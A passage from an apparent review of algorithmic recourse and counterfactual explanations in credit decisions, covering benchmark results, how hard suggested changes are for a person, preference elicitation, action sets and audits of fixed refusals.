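| C-CHVAE | 100% | 2.118 | 1.037 | 100% | 1.834 | 1.691 |
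| CFVAE | 100% | 2.137 | 0.026 | 100% | 2.742 | 1.471 |

On Credit, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were more than 16 times as far from the person as those of Wachter and colleagues' method, and about six times as far from the data. The second result is surprising because C-CHVAE is designed to keep counterfactuals close to the data, even if that puts them farther from the person. CFVAE's counterfactuals were equally far from the person but about 40 times closer to the data than C-CHVAE's, so using a VAE does not by itself explain the result.

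C-CHVAE's average distance may partly reflect how the benchmark encodes categories. The benchmark scales numerical features from 0 to 1 and one-hot encodes categories with several values. Changing one such category adds a distance of √2, more than moving across the whole range of any numerical feature. Two such changes give a distance of 2, close to C-CHVAE's average. The benchmark therefore scores C-CHVAE by the distance between encoded inputs, which latent distance was supposed to replace.

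However, this does not justify the distance to the data. A counterfactual is at least 1 unit from every training record if none has the same combination of categories. An average of 1.037 suggests that C-CHVAE often produced rare or unseen combinations. Its design allows this because the decoder determines each free feature separately, given the code, the cluster and the protected features. If the code does not store enough about how two categories go together, the decoder can combine values that rarely occur in the same person.

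CFVAE may also have had an easier task. The benchmark lists C-CHVAE, but not CFVAE, as able to hold features fixed. Sex and age group are protected in the Credit data, and a method that can change them has more real records to imitate.

Wachter and colleagues' method has a low distance to the data, but this is limited evidence that its counterfactuals are realistic. If a counterfactual is 0.128 from the applicant, it can be at most 0.128 farther from any training record than she was. The measure also counts training records of both classes, unlike the outlier test in the 2020 study, so the counterfactual may be surrounded by people with the bad outcome.

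A method can also easily do well on this measure without giving useful advice. A program could take one approved borrower from a crowded part of the data and return that person's record to every applicant. All its counterfactuals would be valid and close to the data. The distance from each applicant would reveal part of the problem, but the benchmark's basic measures don't cover whether different people get different advice. CFVAE's 0.026 could therefore come from good individual advice or from something close to this program.

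The two studies are less contradictory than they appear, because Pawelczyk and colleagues did not compare C-CHVAE with Wachter and colleagues' method. Growing Spheres is the only competing method included in both studies. In the benchmark, its counterfactuals' distance to the data was 1.063 on Credit, almost the same as C-CHVAE's, and 3.400 on Adult, twice C-CHVAE's. On COMPAS, it did better than C-CHVAE, at 0.022 against 0.146. C-CHVAE's advantage in realism seems to depend on the data set and the competing method.

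The Credit data also differ between the two studies. Ahmed and colleagues cite Give Me Some Credit as their source, but their version includes sex and age group and has 20 columns after encoding. The version in the 2020 study had ten features, all of them amounts or counts. C-CHVAE may have performed better on data without categorical features.

The methods' settings could also matter. Ahmed and colleagues used the published defaults, or balanced values where there was no clear default, because tuning all 27 methods would have taken too much computation. A VAE whose settings suit one data set may reconstruct another poorly. They marked C-CHVAE's original claims as only partially verified because they had no precise published figures to compare with their own. Chance in the selection of the 50 people is a less likely explanation, since validity and distance from the person changed little when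 they repeated the COMPAS tests with four different samples.

REVISE's results suggest that searching a latent space can be useful even if the distance between codes is a poor way to choose the result. Like C-CHVAE, REVISE searches a latent space, but it measures distance in the original features. On both data sets, its counterfactuals were much closer to the person and to the data than C-CHVAE's. However, REVISE found fewer valid counterfactuals, so its averages may exclude some of the harder cases.

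### Explaining the classifier or the generative model

Even when a latent search returns a realistic record, the realism may come from the generative model and reveal little about the classifier. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, illustrate this by altering a handwritten nine so that a classifier reads it as a seven. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine, while REVISE produced one much more like a seven. The classifier was highly confident that both were sevens, so both were valid counterfactuals. Someone who saw only the REVISE image would think that the classifier had learned what a seven looks like.

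Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the desired class. (Pawelczyk and colleagues had used the same word for counterfactuals consistent with the data.) To test this, they start with random records and repeatedly adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the classifier's raw score for the desired class. The resulting records approximate what the classifier treats as typical of that class. They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness as its average distance from these records, and its implausibility as its average distance from real people with the desired outcome.

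Their method, ECCCo, searches the features directly and needs no separate generative model. It penalises distance from the person, a low raw score for the desired class, and uncertainty about the prediction. They tested it on groups of ordinary neural networks and on groups of joint energy models, which are classifiers trained to generate realistic records as well as to sort them. The results for Give Me Some Credit were:

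| Method | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.95 | 4.10 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| REVISE | 0.63 | 4.09 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| ECCCo | 2.13 | 3.84 | 0.78 | 1.20 |

The two kinds of classifier had learned very different things, judging by the unfaithfulness scores, but REVISE's counterfactuals were equally plausible for both. An auditor could not have used their realism to tell the good classifier from the bad one. The same is true of Wachter and colleagues' method, whose counterfactuals stay close to the person whichever classifier they explain. Only ECCCo's counterfactuals became much less plausible when the classifier had learned an unrealistic picture of good borrowers.

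How much this matters depends on the purpose of the counterfactual. For someone who wants to understand or contest a decision, a realistic counterfactual can hide the fact that the classifier would also have accepted an absurd one. An applicant who wants advice has less reason to object, because the classifier will approve her once she matches any valid counterfactual, whichever method produced it. With the ordinary networks, ECCCo would give her worse advice than REVISE, because its counterfactuals reflect the unrealistic features that the classifier associates with good borrowers. However, if the generative model's decoder reproduces some kinds of people poorly, the search may never propose the option that would suit her best.

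A measure that averages over many approved people favours profiles near the middle of the group, so a counterfactual can score badly even if it closely resembles a small but real group of borrowers. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the distance chosen for each type of data. Their faithfulness test also requires gradients, so it cannot be used on decision trees.

### Training the classifier to have plausible counterfactuals

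Several of the same researchers answered the objection in 2026 by changing the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* describes a method that generates counterfactuals during training and compares each one with a real person who has the desired outcome. It adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

E(x⁺) − E(x′)

Here x⁺ is the real person, x′ is the counterfactual, and the energy E is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the desired outcome. Suppose a borrower who repaid has a score of 2 and an odd-looking counterfactual has a score of 3. The term is then −2 − (−3) = 1. Training reduces it by raising the borrower's score and lowering the counterfactual's. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real borrowers, the two effects start to cancel out.

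If a feature such as age is protected, the method copies the counterfactual's age into the real person's record before comparing the two, so the classifier must be trained to separate them using features that people can change. The method also saves the early stages of each search, before any feature has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the classifier to keep its original decision for them. This makes it harder to change a decision with the tiny changes typical of adversarial examples.

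The researchers used ECCCo to generate counterfactuals for the resulting classifiers and for conventionally trained neural networks. With the new classifiers, the average distance from counterfactuals to real people with the desired outcome was about 10% lower on Give Me Some Credit, California housing data and a set of credit-card records, but hardly different on Adult. The researchers suspect that Adult's many categorical features made it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. On a second measure, which compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with that of real people, implausibility was 34% lower on Adult and between 25% and 63% lower on the other three.

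This approach builds plausibility into the classifier, so realistic advice for an applicant no longer depends on a separate generative model. But the changes may be larger. With age protected, the average L1 distance to a valid counterfactual rose by 18% on the credit-card records. The lender also has to replace its classifier, which can change who gets a loan.

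## Does distance measure a person's effort?

An 18% longer distance makes advice harder to follow only if distance reflects effort. Most search methods assume it does. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) describes the assumption that people accept and act on the recommendation whose counterfactual is closest to their present data.

There is a good case for using distance to measure effort. A larger change to a single feature is seldom easier than a smaller one. For example, someone who can raise her income by £15,000 can usually raise it by £5,000. Psychologists have found that people prefer explanations that cite fewer causes, which favours L0, the number of features changed. Distance also puts all applicants and methods on the same scale, and the lender can compute it without asking anyone about their health or family.

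The difficulty is in comparing different features, because a distance applies the same exchange rate between income and debt to everyone.

### Car-loan applicants in Japan

Tominaga and colleagues tested the assumption on 362 people in Japan who had jobs, were interested in a car loan, had no existing loans and earned less than 10 million yen a year. The participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They gave 16 details about themselves, including their education, position at work, working hours and whether they used LinkedIn. Two weeks later, everyone received a refusal and five recommendations.

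Each of the five recommendations was the profile of a real person, from a pool of 4,057, who earned a third more than the participant. One differed from the participant in the fewest features (L0). Another had the smallest L1 distance, with each feature scaled by its range, and the other three were chosen at random. The researchers ruled out some impossible changes, such as losing a degree.

Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out to get the loan. This gave 1,810 sets of ratings. Tominaga and colleagues dropped 72 because the participant considered at least one of the changes impossible, and analysed the other 1,738.

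Neither distance was significantly related to how reasonable people found the explanation. People's willingness to act fell as the distance grew, then levelled off.

The participants' remarks help explain the difference. One person, whose only suggested change was from junior college to a university degree, wrote "That's it?" and gave the explanation a 2. Another received ten changes, including a rise from ordinary employee to company president, and gave the explanation a 7 because "The career is too different". Participants preferred small changes when judging plans. One who was asked to work 8 to 10 hours a day instead of 6 to 8 wrote, "If it was just working hours, I'd do it in a heartbeat". Another, who faced 11 changes, objected, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan".

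The first question is about understanding the decision, and a long list of shortcomings can explain a refusal convincingly without giving the applicant a usable plan. The sceptics also had some reason for doubt, because the hidden rule refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. Tominaga and colleagues had left income out of the profiles so that the recommendations would not all mention it. A degree would have helped only if it led to higher pay. People might find a small change more convincing if it would actually reverse the decision.

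The levelling off may be partly due to how the distance is scaled. Rising from employee to president adds 1 to the L1 distance because it covers the whole range of positions, but starting to use LinkedIn also adds 1. A better scale might have kept predicting willingness at longer distances. The ratings also record only what people said they would do.

### Learning from the closest counterfactual

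A short distance can also help people learn how a model works. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with an online game called Alien Zoo. Players start with ten aliens and feed them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model then determines how much the pack grows or shrinks. One plant helps the pack grow, but only in combination with suitable amounts of at least one of two others, and players have to discover this themselves.

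The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw which choices would have given better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw only combinations that appeared in the training data, which Kuhl and colleagues called plausible. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for problems such as inattention, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

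The closest group had significantly larger packs than the plausible group in rounds 11 and 12, although the researchers had expected plausible counterfactuals to work better. The difference over the whole game was not significant. The groups did not differ in how quickly they made decisions or how helpful they found the feedback. When asked which plants mattered, only the plausible group did better than chance, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

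Every change in this game took a few clicks, so the result doesn't measure effort. It does suggest that people learn more easily from a counterfactual that resembles what they just did. The game also put plausible counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The full data set contained every combination of plants, and the researchers trained the model on a small sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Combinations missing from the sample were as realistic as those in it. The plausible group therefore got larger changes without the benefit plausibility is supposed to bring.

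### Personal weights and limits

If people disagree about how hard different changes are, each person may need their own distance. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared ordinary L1 distance with a weighted version:

Σ_i w_i |x′_i − x_i| / range_i

The weight w_i is larger for features that are harder to change. In a pilot study, the researchers chose one set of weights for everyone. Twenty people each saw 20 invented loan refusals and chose between two recommendations, one closer by ordinary distance and the other closer by weighted distance. They preferred the one closer by ordinary distance about 64% of the time. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, although the weights treated the smaller loan as the easier change. Because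 the two measures disagreed in every pair, the 64% shows that ordinary distance did better than the researchers' guesses, but not how often people prefer the closer of any two recommendations.

In the main study, researchers interviewed 41 participants twice. In the first interview, each participant made 25 choices, which the researchers used to estimate that person's weights. In the second, each made 15 new choices between an option with the lower ordinary distance and one with the lower personally weighted distance. They chose the latter 80.2% of the time. With weights shared by everyone, most participants had agreed with the weighted distance only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance.

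The interviewers also looked for limits. If someone preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing less, the interviewer raised the income target to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on until the person switched or refused both. One participant would not accept a target credit score above 780, because reaching one would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

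L^p distances have no such limits, since a slightly larger change adds only slightly more distance. Limits could also help explain the levelling off in Japan, because once a recommendation contains one change that a person will not make, further changes hardly matter.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a simple model of how people choose. It discards any recommendation that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest personal distance. It correctly predicted 27 of the 32 choices where both options were within the limits. But the model was based on the same interviews those choices came from, so it still needs a test on new people. The researchers recruited participants partly through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and the participants were imagining someone else's finances.

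### Turning comparisons into costs

The personal weights came from a method described by Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*. Few people could say how many times harder it is to move house than to get a raise, but many could say which is harder. The Bradley–Terry model turns such answers into numbers. It gives each feature f a strength β_f, and the probability that someone finds f easier to change than g is

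e^β_f / (e^β_f + e^β_g)

Suppose an applicant says in three comparisons out of four that cutting her debt is easier than raising her income. The odds are 3 to 1, so e^β is three times as large for debt as for income. If the odds are 2 to 1 that raising her income is easier than moving house, the model gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, that cutting her debt is easier than moving, even though she never compared the two.

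Rawal and Lakkaraju show why a ranking alone is not enough. A 28-year-old asks for a loan of $12,000 and the lender refuses. He could ask for $10,000 and wait until he is 31, or he could move from the city to a suburb and raise his income from $2,000 to $3,000. Suppose e^β is 10 for the loan amount, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age. To compare the two recommendations, they average the probabilities over all pairs with one feature from each:

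(10/13 + 10/12 + 1/4 + 1/3) / 4 ≈ 0.55

The first recommendation is slightly more likely to be the easier one. If the values are instead 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking of the features is the same, but the average falls to 0.32 and the second recommendation is more likely to be easier.

Rawal and Lakkaraju define the cost of changing a feature as −β. This is a problem for a search that adds up costs, because the comparisons determine only the differences between the strengths. With the first set of values, the costs are about −2.30 for the loan amount, −1.10 for address and −0.69 for income. Changing the amount and address together then costs −3.40, less than changing income alone. If we add 3 to every cost, all the probabilities stay the same, but the pair now costs 2.60, more than the 2.31 for income alone. The zero point has to come from something other than these comparisons, such as an assumption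 built into the estimate or a question about whether two particular changes together are easier than a third.

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) had already used the model to learn a single set of costs for everyone. A later paper by the same two researchers found, in simulations with 20 features, that comparisons between whole recommendations were enough to estimate each feature's cost. Choudhury and colleagues then tried the approach with real people.

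### Several options for an unknown person

A lender that knows nothing about an applicant's preferences can offer several recommendations and hope that one suits her. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, choose the set by its expected minimum cost:

(1/M) Σ_i min_{x′ ∈ S} C_i(x, x′)

S is the set of options, and C₁ to C_M are cost functions that the applicant might plausibly have. For each function, the formula takes the lowest cost of any option in S, because she needs to carry out only one. It then averages these minimums.

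Take the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000. Suppose she is equally likely to be someone who can easily earn more or someone who can easily pay off debt:

| Option | Cost if earning more is easy | Cost if paying off debt is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000, same debt | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Same income, no debt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Income of £39,000, debt of £3,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

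If the lender can make only one recommendation, the compromise in the last row has the lowest expected cost. But if it can make two, the best pair is the first two rows, with an expected minimum cost of 0.2. Replacing either of them with the compromise raises this to 0.35.

Yadav and colleagues generated cost functions at random. Each one represents a simulated person who is willing to change only some features and prefers some of these changes to others. The cost of a change depends partly on the percentile shift and partly on the number of steps. Going from high school to a master's degree, for example, counts as two steps. Their method used 1,000 cost functions to choose ten options per person. They then tested the options on new simulated people and counted a person as satisfied if at least one option had a cost below 1. Closeness in the table runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means no change.

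| Method | Adult: closeness | Adult: satisfied | COMPAS: closeness | COMPAS: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 65.8 | 2.5% | 65.0 | 0.4% |
| FACE | 92.2 | 15.2% | 94.2 | 12.2% |
| Ustun and colleagues | 74.7 | 49.9% | 80.5 | 65.8% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 81.7 | 75.8% | 78.5 | 83.7% |

FACE's options were the closest on both data sets, but they satisfied few of the simulated people, many of whom were unwilling to change one of the features involved. However, these people were newly drawn from the same random process that the winning method, unlike its competitors, had used to choose its options.

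The researchers also told human judges the preferences of 100 simulated people and asked them to judge recommendations as if they were those people. The judges preferred the new method's recommendation in 57% of cases and Ustun and colleagues' in 25%, with no preference in the rest. So the method's recommendations fit a given set of preferences, but the test doesn't show whether real people's preferences resemble the simulated ones. The later version of the work, *INSPIRE* (2024), also measures satisfaction by simulating each person's costs.

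### Asking the applicant

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, object that a set of options chosen without asking the person may contain nothing she is able to do. In their example, a lender advises someone to reduce her monthly expenses, but they are high because she has recently fallen ill, which is not recorded in her profile.

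The PEAR method estimates how hard different changes are for a loan applicant by having her choose between plans. It starts with a probability distribution over these difficulties and shows her a few plans, typically two to four. After each choice, it updates the distribution and selects the next set of plans to be as informative as possible. Suppose the lender thinks earning more and paying off debt are equally likely to be the easier change for her, and assumes that people choose the plan that is easier for them 80% of the time. If she picks the debt plan once, the probability that paying off debt is easier for her rises to 80%. A second such choice raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%. Because the method allows for mistakes, one careless choice doesn't rule anything out.

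PEAR's cost function can also take account of the order of the steps. The cost of changing feature k from s_k to s′_k is

w_k |s′_k − s_k| + Σ_j w_jk s_j

where the sum covers other features that make this change easier or harder. Suppose gaining a qualification takes someone from level 1 to level 2 and costs 1, while getting a raise costs 5 minus twice her level of qualification. If she asks for the raise first, the steps cost 3 and 1, a total of 4. If she gains the qualification first, they cost 1 and 1, a total of 2. An L^p distance would be the same in both cases, since it depends only on where she starts and ends.

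De Toni and colleagues report that their method, after asking a person only a handful of questions, produces plans that take up to 50% less effort than those of methods that ignore individual preferences. Measuring this reduction requires knowing how much effort each change truly takes a person, which is possible only for simulated people.

PEAR requires information about which features affect how hard it is to change others. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, avoid this requirement by learning a squared Mahalanobis distance, (x′ − x)ᵀA(x′ − x), for each person. They learn the matrix A from that person's answers to questions about their preferences instead of from the population.

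In the simplest case, the matrix A weights income by a and debt by b, with no interaction between them. With amounts in thousands of pounds, raising income by 15 gives a squared distance of 225a, and clearing a debt of 5 gives 25b. If the applicant prefers to clear the debt, then 25b is at most 225a, which rules out every matrix with b greater than 9a. The next question is the one that cuts the remaining set of matrices closest to its middle. The method also allows a small margin of error, since people's answers can be inconsistent.

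Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025), in *HARE*, argue that people should compare complete counterfactuals, because a preference for changing one feature can lead to bad advice. Suppose someone has an income of 100 and a credit score of 20, and says she would rather change her income. A method that follows this preference might tell her to raise it to 150 and keep the same score. She might much prefer an income of 110 and a score of 25, but she would not know this was possible until she saw it.

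Kancheti and colleagues' method starts with a recommendation from any existing search and generates varied alternatives around it. It moves each alternative back towards the applicant, stopping just past the decision boundary, so that she does not have to consider needlessly large changes. Her choices then guide the next set of alternatives. Kancheti and colleagues allow each person up to 30 questions, whereas an earlier method, HIP-CORE, required more than 300 numerical ratings. They combined their method with six existing ones and tested it on three data sets. The combinations did better than the existing methods alone, but the preferences were again simulated.

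Even honest answers may reflect more than effort. Nguyen and colleagues assume that people choose whichever recommendation takes less effort, but some of Choudhury and colleagues' participants also considered long-term benefits, such as the value of a higher credit score. Someone might choose a degree over a second job because she wants the degree, even if it takes more work. This may not matter to a lender that wants advice people will follow, but the lender should not report the resulting number as the applicant's effort.

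### Language models as stand-ins

A detailed cost function can require asking applicants many questions, which takes up their time. The Japanese study divided positions at work into ten levels, which allow 45 different promotions. Comparing every pair of these promotions would take 990 questions, and position is only one of the 16 features.

In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) used large language models instead of people to supply such labels, with prompts that described what a good cost function should satisfy. They also proposed four tests of whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only with the additional labels from language models. Kenny and colleagues recommend this combination in practice. The result supports learning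 costs from comparisons, and suggests that the small number of human answers may have limited the approach. However, a cost function that meets the minimum requirements may still fail to predict what a particular applicant will find hard.

There is some evidence that language models can predict people's choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in things such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

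A model can pass this test without using any information about the individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer one life to the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always predicts the majority preference will match the preferences of 70% of people. It will be wrong about everyone in the minority, which may well include the applicant with high medical bills.

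A lender could combine labels from a language model with the applicant's own answers. PEAR can start from the preferences of a population or the opinions of experts, and it could also start from these labels. The applicant's answers would then correct the estimates of effort where she differs from the majority, and she would have fewer questions to answer than if the lender started with no information.

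## Which changes are open to a person?

Estimates of difficulty learned from an applicant's answers help to rank the changes she could make, but some changes are impossible. Nobody can change their place of birth or undo a past default. Age and the length of a credit history can only increase, and only as fast as time passes. Whether people can change their savings, working hours or qualifications depends on their circumstances. For example, one applicant can take an extra shift, while another can't because she has to collect her child from school.

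Dividing features into protected and free ones is too coarse to show which changes a person can make. Protecting age rules out the advice to wait two years and apply again, and leaving working hours free can lead to advice to work more for people who can't.

### Action sets

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, describe a person's options with an action set, A(x), which contains every action open to someone with data x. Each action a is a list of changes, one per feature, and leads to the new profile x + a. The set can restrict a feature to certain values, such as whole numbers of credit cards. It can allow a feature to change in only one direction, such as letting a person gain a PhD but not lose one. It can also rule out certain combinations of changes.

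Take the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, and suppose that she once defaulted on a loan. Her lender's score is income minus three times debt, in thousands of pounds, minus 5 for anyone who has ever defaulted. She scores 30 − 15 − 5 = 10 and needs 30. Her action set is as follows:

- Her income can rise by 3 if she works extra shifts, or by 6 if she takes a course and changes jobs.
- Her debt can fall by any whole number up to 5.
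- The record of the default stays.
- If she takes the course, the fees leave her enough to pay off at most 2 of her debt.

Ustun and colleagues search such a set by integer programming, a standard technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each permitted change gets a switch, which is 1 if she makes the change and 0 if she doesn't. Let v₃ and v₆ be the switches for the two raises, and w₁ to w₅ the switches for paying off 1 to 5 of debt. At most one v and one w can be on. She needs 20 more points, so

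3v₃ + 6v₆ + 3w₁ + 6w₂ + 9w₃ + 12w₄ + 15w₅ ≥ 20

and the joint limit is

v₆ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ ≤ 1

The solver looks for the lowest-cost combination of switches that satisfies every condition. Almost any formula can set the costs, because the program reads them from a table computed in advance. The classifier has to be linear, because the program adds up points.

In this case no combination works:

| Rise in income | Most debt she can also pay off | Highest score |
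|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 28 |
| 6 | 2 | 22 |

Her refusal is fixed, meaning that no permitted action can reverse it. Without the joint limit, she could reach 31. If the lender counted only recent defaults and hers was old, she could reach 33.

Ustun and colleagues found that a similar feature, which recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, left some refused people with no way to get approved in an experiment on data about 30,000 credit card customers. They trained nine versions of a linear model with different penalties for using many features. The error rates were almost the same. The versions with weak penalties gave every refused person some way to get approved, but those with stronger penalties did not, because they dropped features that people could change. The researchers suggested replacing the default feature with one that recorded only recent defaults.

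The solver took less than a tenth of a second per person to return either the easiest action or a proof that none existed. Most search methods cannot provide this proof, since failing to find a counterfactual does not show that none exists.

The proof is only as reliable as the limits in the action set, though. Ustun and colleagues show that if features have no upper bound, a linear classifier with even one changeable feature leaves everyone a way to approval. The applicant above would need only a £20,000 raise. They recommend generous bounds, so that auditors don't wrongly conclude from a strict assumption that someone has no way to approval. But a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million may then count as an option, and whoever audits the model has to notice how difficult that would be.

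### Reachable sets

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, extended such proofs to models that are not linear. They first list a person's reachable set, which contains every profile that the action set allows:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

The applicant's reachable set has 15 profiles, including her present one: six levels of debt without a raise, six with the smaller raise and three with the larger one. The lender runs each profile through its model. If the model approves any of them, she has an option. If it refuses them all, her refusal is fixed, provided the list is complete. If the list is incomplete, she may still have an option that the lender didn't check.

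To build the list, a solver finds the smallest permitted action, records the resulting profile, forbids that action and repeats until no actions remain. The solver can list features separately when no joint limit connects them. If the applicant could also choose freely among four repayment periods, the solver would list the 15 profiles and the four periods separately, then combine them into 60 profiles. The lists don't depend on the model, so a lender can reuse them to test a new model.

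Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 borrowers and two features, both of which can change only from no to yes:

| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | approve |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | approve |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | approve |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | refuse |

People in the last row cannot reach any other row, so all 42 have fixed refusals, including the 15 who repaid. A 59-year-old who has applied before would get a loan today but a fixed refusal next year. The only way to avoid fixed refusals here is to approve the last row too, which lowers the model's accuracy from 68% to 60%.

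A lender can sometimes rule out a fixed refusal by counting. The model refuses 15 of the 90 borrowers who repaid. Someone under 60 who has applied before can reach two profiles, which contain 40 of the 90. Even if all 15 refusals fell among these 40, the model would still approve the other 25, so at least one of the two profiles must lead to approval. The same holds for any model that refuses fewer than 40 of the 90.

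The researchers then tested three kinds of model on three sets of credit data. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. The table gives the share of refused people whose refusal was fixed:

| Data set | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

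These action sets contained only limits that apply to everyone. For example, an account cannot become two years older unless its owner does too. Personal limits can only shrink a reachable set, so the true shares must be at least as high. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that such an audit can flag a harmful model but cannot certify a safe one. They also had to divide amounts such as income into bands, because the method needs a finite list.

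On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants about equally well, so a lender could avoid many fixed refusals by choosing XGBoost. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest had by far the fewest fixed refusals. A lender therefore has to run the audit on its own data.

When the researchers imposed only whole-number and one-way limits on HELOC, about 99% of the people refused by logistic regression seemed to have an option. With all the limits in place, 77.8% did, and most of the drop came from joint limits, which link several features. The software of Ustun and colleagues, as tested here, enforced limits on single features but not joint ones, and it gave impossible advice to 41.1% of these people. DiCE has the same weakness and also misses options that exist. For XGBoost on HELOC, it found nothing for 42.7% of refused people, although about half of those people did have a way to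 get approved.

A lender can also fail to notice that a fixed refusal was a mistake. It never sees whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so new data may not correct the model. Some systems should give fixed refusals, however, such as spam filters, which work badly if senders can get past them by changing a few words.

### From a feature to an action

Even a reachable profile does not specify what the applicant should do. Barocas and colleagues point out that "increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working more hours. Suppose the lender also considers how long applicants have been in their job. If she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again even though her income has reached the target. If she stays and waits for a raise, she may need a smaller increase than the one in the counterfactual,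 because her time in the job will also have grown.

Time also affects which advice is best. Suppose she could qualify either with $5,000 more income or with six more months in her job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait. If she needs the loan now and has an offer from another employer, the income target is more useful, provided the move does not count against her.

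A short explanation can mislead an applicant by what it omits. If it mentions only income and debt, she has no reason to think that changing jobs is risky. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their own lists of recommendations have this problem, and suggest adding the features that must not change or recommending changes large enough to leave a safety margin. But a margin can itself lead to a refusal if the model approves people with two to four years in a job and refuses those with five.

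Other consequences fall outside the lender's data. An applicant who stays in her job to satisfy the lender may give up better health insurance elsewhere. To account for this, the lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give her more control over her life would require the lender to intrude on it.

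Asking applicants about their preferences reduces the intrusion, since each applicant decides what to disclose, but it doesn't address the lender's interests. Barocas and colleagues compare the lender with a lawyer, whose clients also reveal private matters and often follow advice they can't check. But the lender doesn't have a lawyer's legal duty to act in the client's interest, and could choose the recommendation that leads to the most profitable interest rate. Barocas and colleagues propose exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions, and requiring them at least to disclose how they generate explanations.

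### Recourse and planning

Being refused a loan can disrupt much more than the purchase it was for. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. People make such plans only if they can expect to recover when a step fails.

The argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that some goods are valuable because they benefit people across many possible situations. A friend, for example, helps you now and would also help you if things went badly. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano similarly think that people have recourse when they can get harmful decisions reversed in a range of situations and know this in advance. For readers who prefer Kant, they also offer an argument based on the dignity of people who set their own goals and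 direct their own lives.

Fixed refusals are therefore a concern even for people who have just received a loan. If a single default would shut a borrower out permanently, she already lacks the security that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe, but an audit that covers only refused applicants would miss her.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also object to letting engineers decide which changes are possible. They want panels of affected people and subject experts to draw up the action sets instead. Ustun and colleagues, for example, had treated debt, savings accounts and retirement accounts as changeable. But an American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down, and can rarely clear it through bankruptcy. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open the accounts.

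A panel could add limits on combining changes that a data dictionary does not show. Someone may be able to cut spending, pay off debt or study for a master's degree, but not all three at once. Advice from different institutions can also conflict. Research universities may tell an unsuccessful job candidate to publish more, while teaching colleges may tell the same person to stop publishing and gain teaching experience. Neither institution's action set would include the other's demands.

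Very demanding advice can do harm, because people who can't follow it may blame themselves. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest setting a limit on the burden. If even the easiest route exceeds it, the lender would still show the applicant that route but warn her that it is probably too burdensome. This fits well with the generous bounds of Ustun and colleagues, since the lender would neither hide the option nor present it as reasonable. If a large share of applicants were over the limit, that would suggest that the problem lies in the system and not with them.

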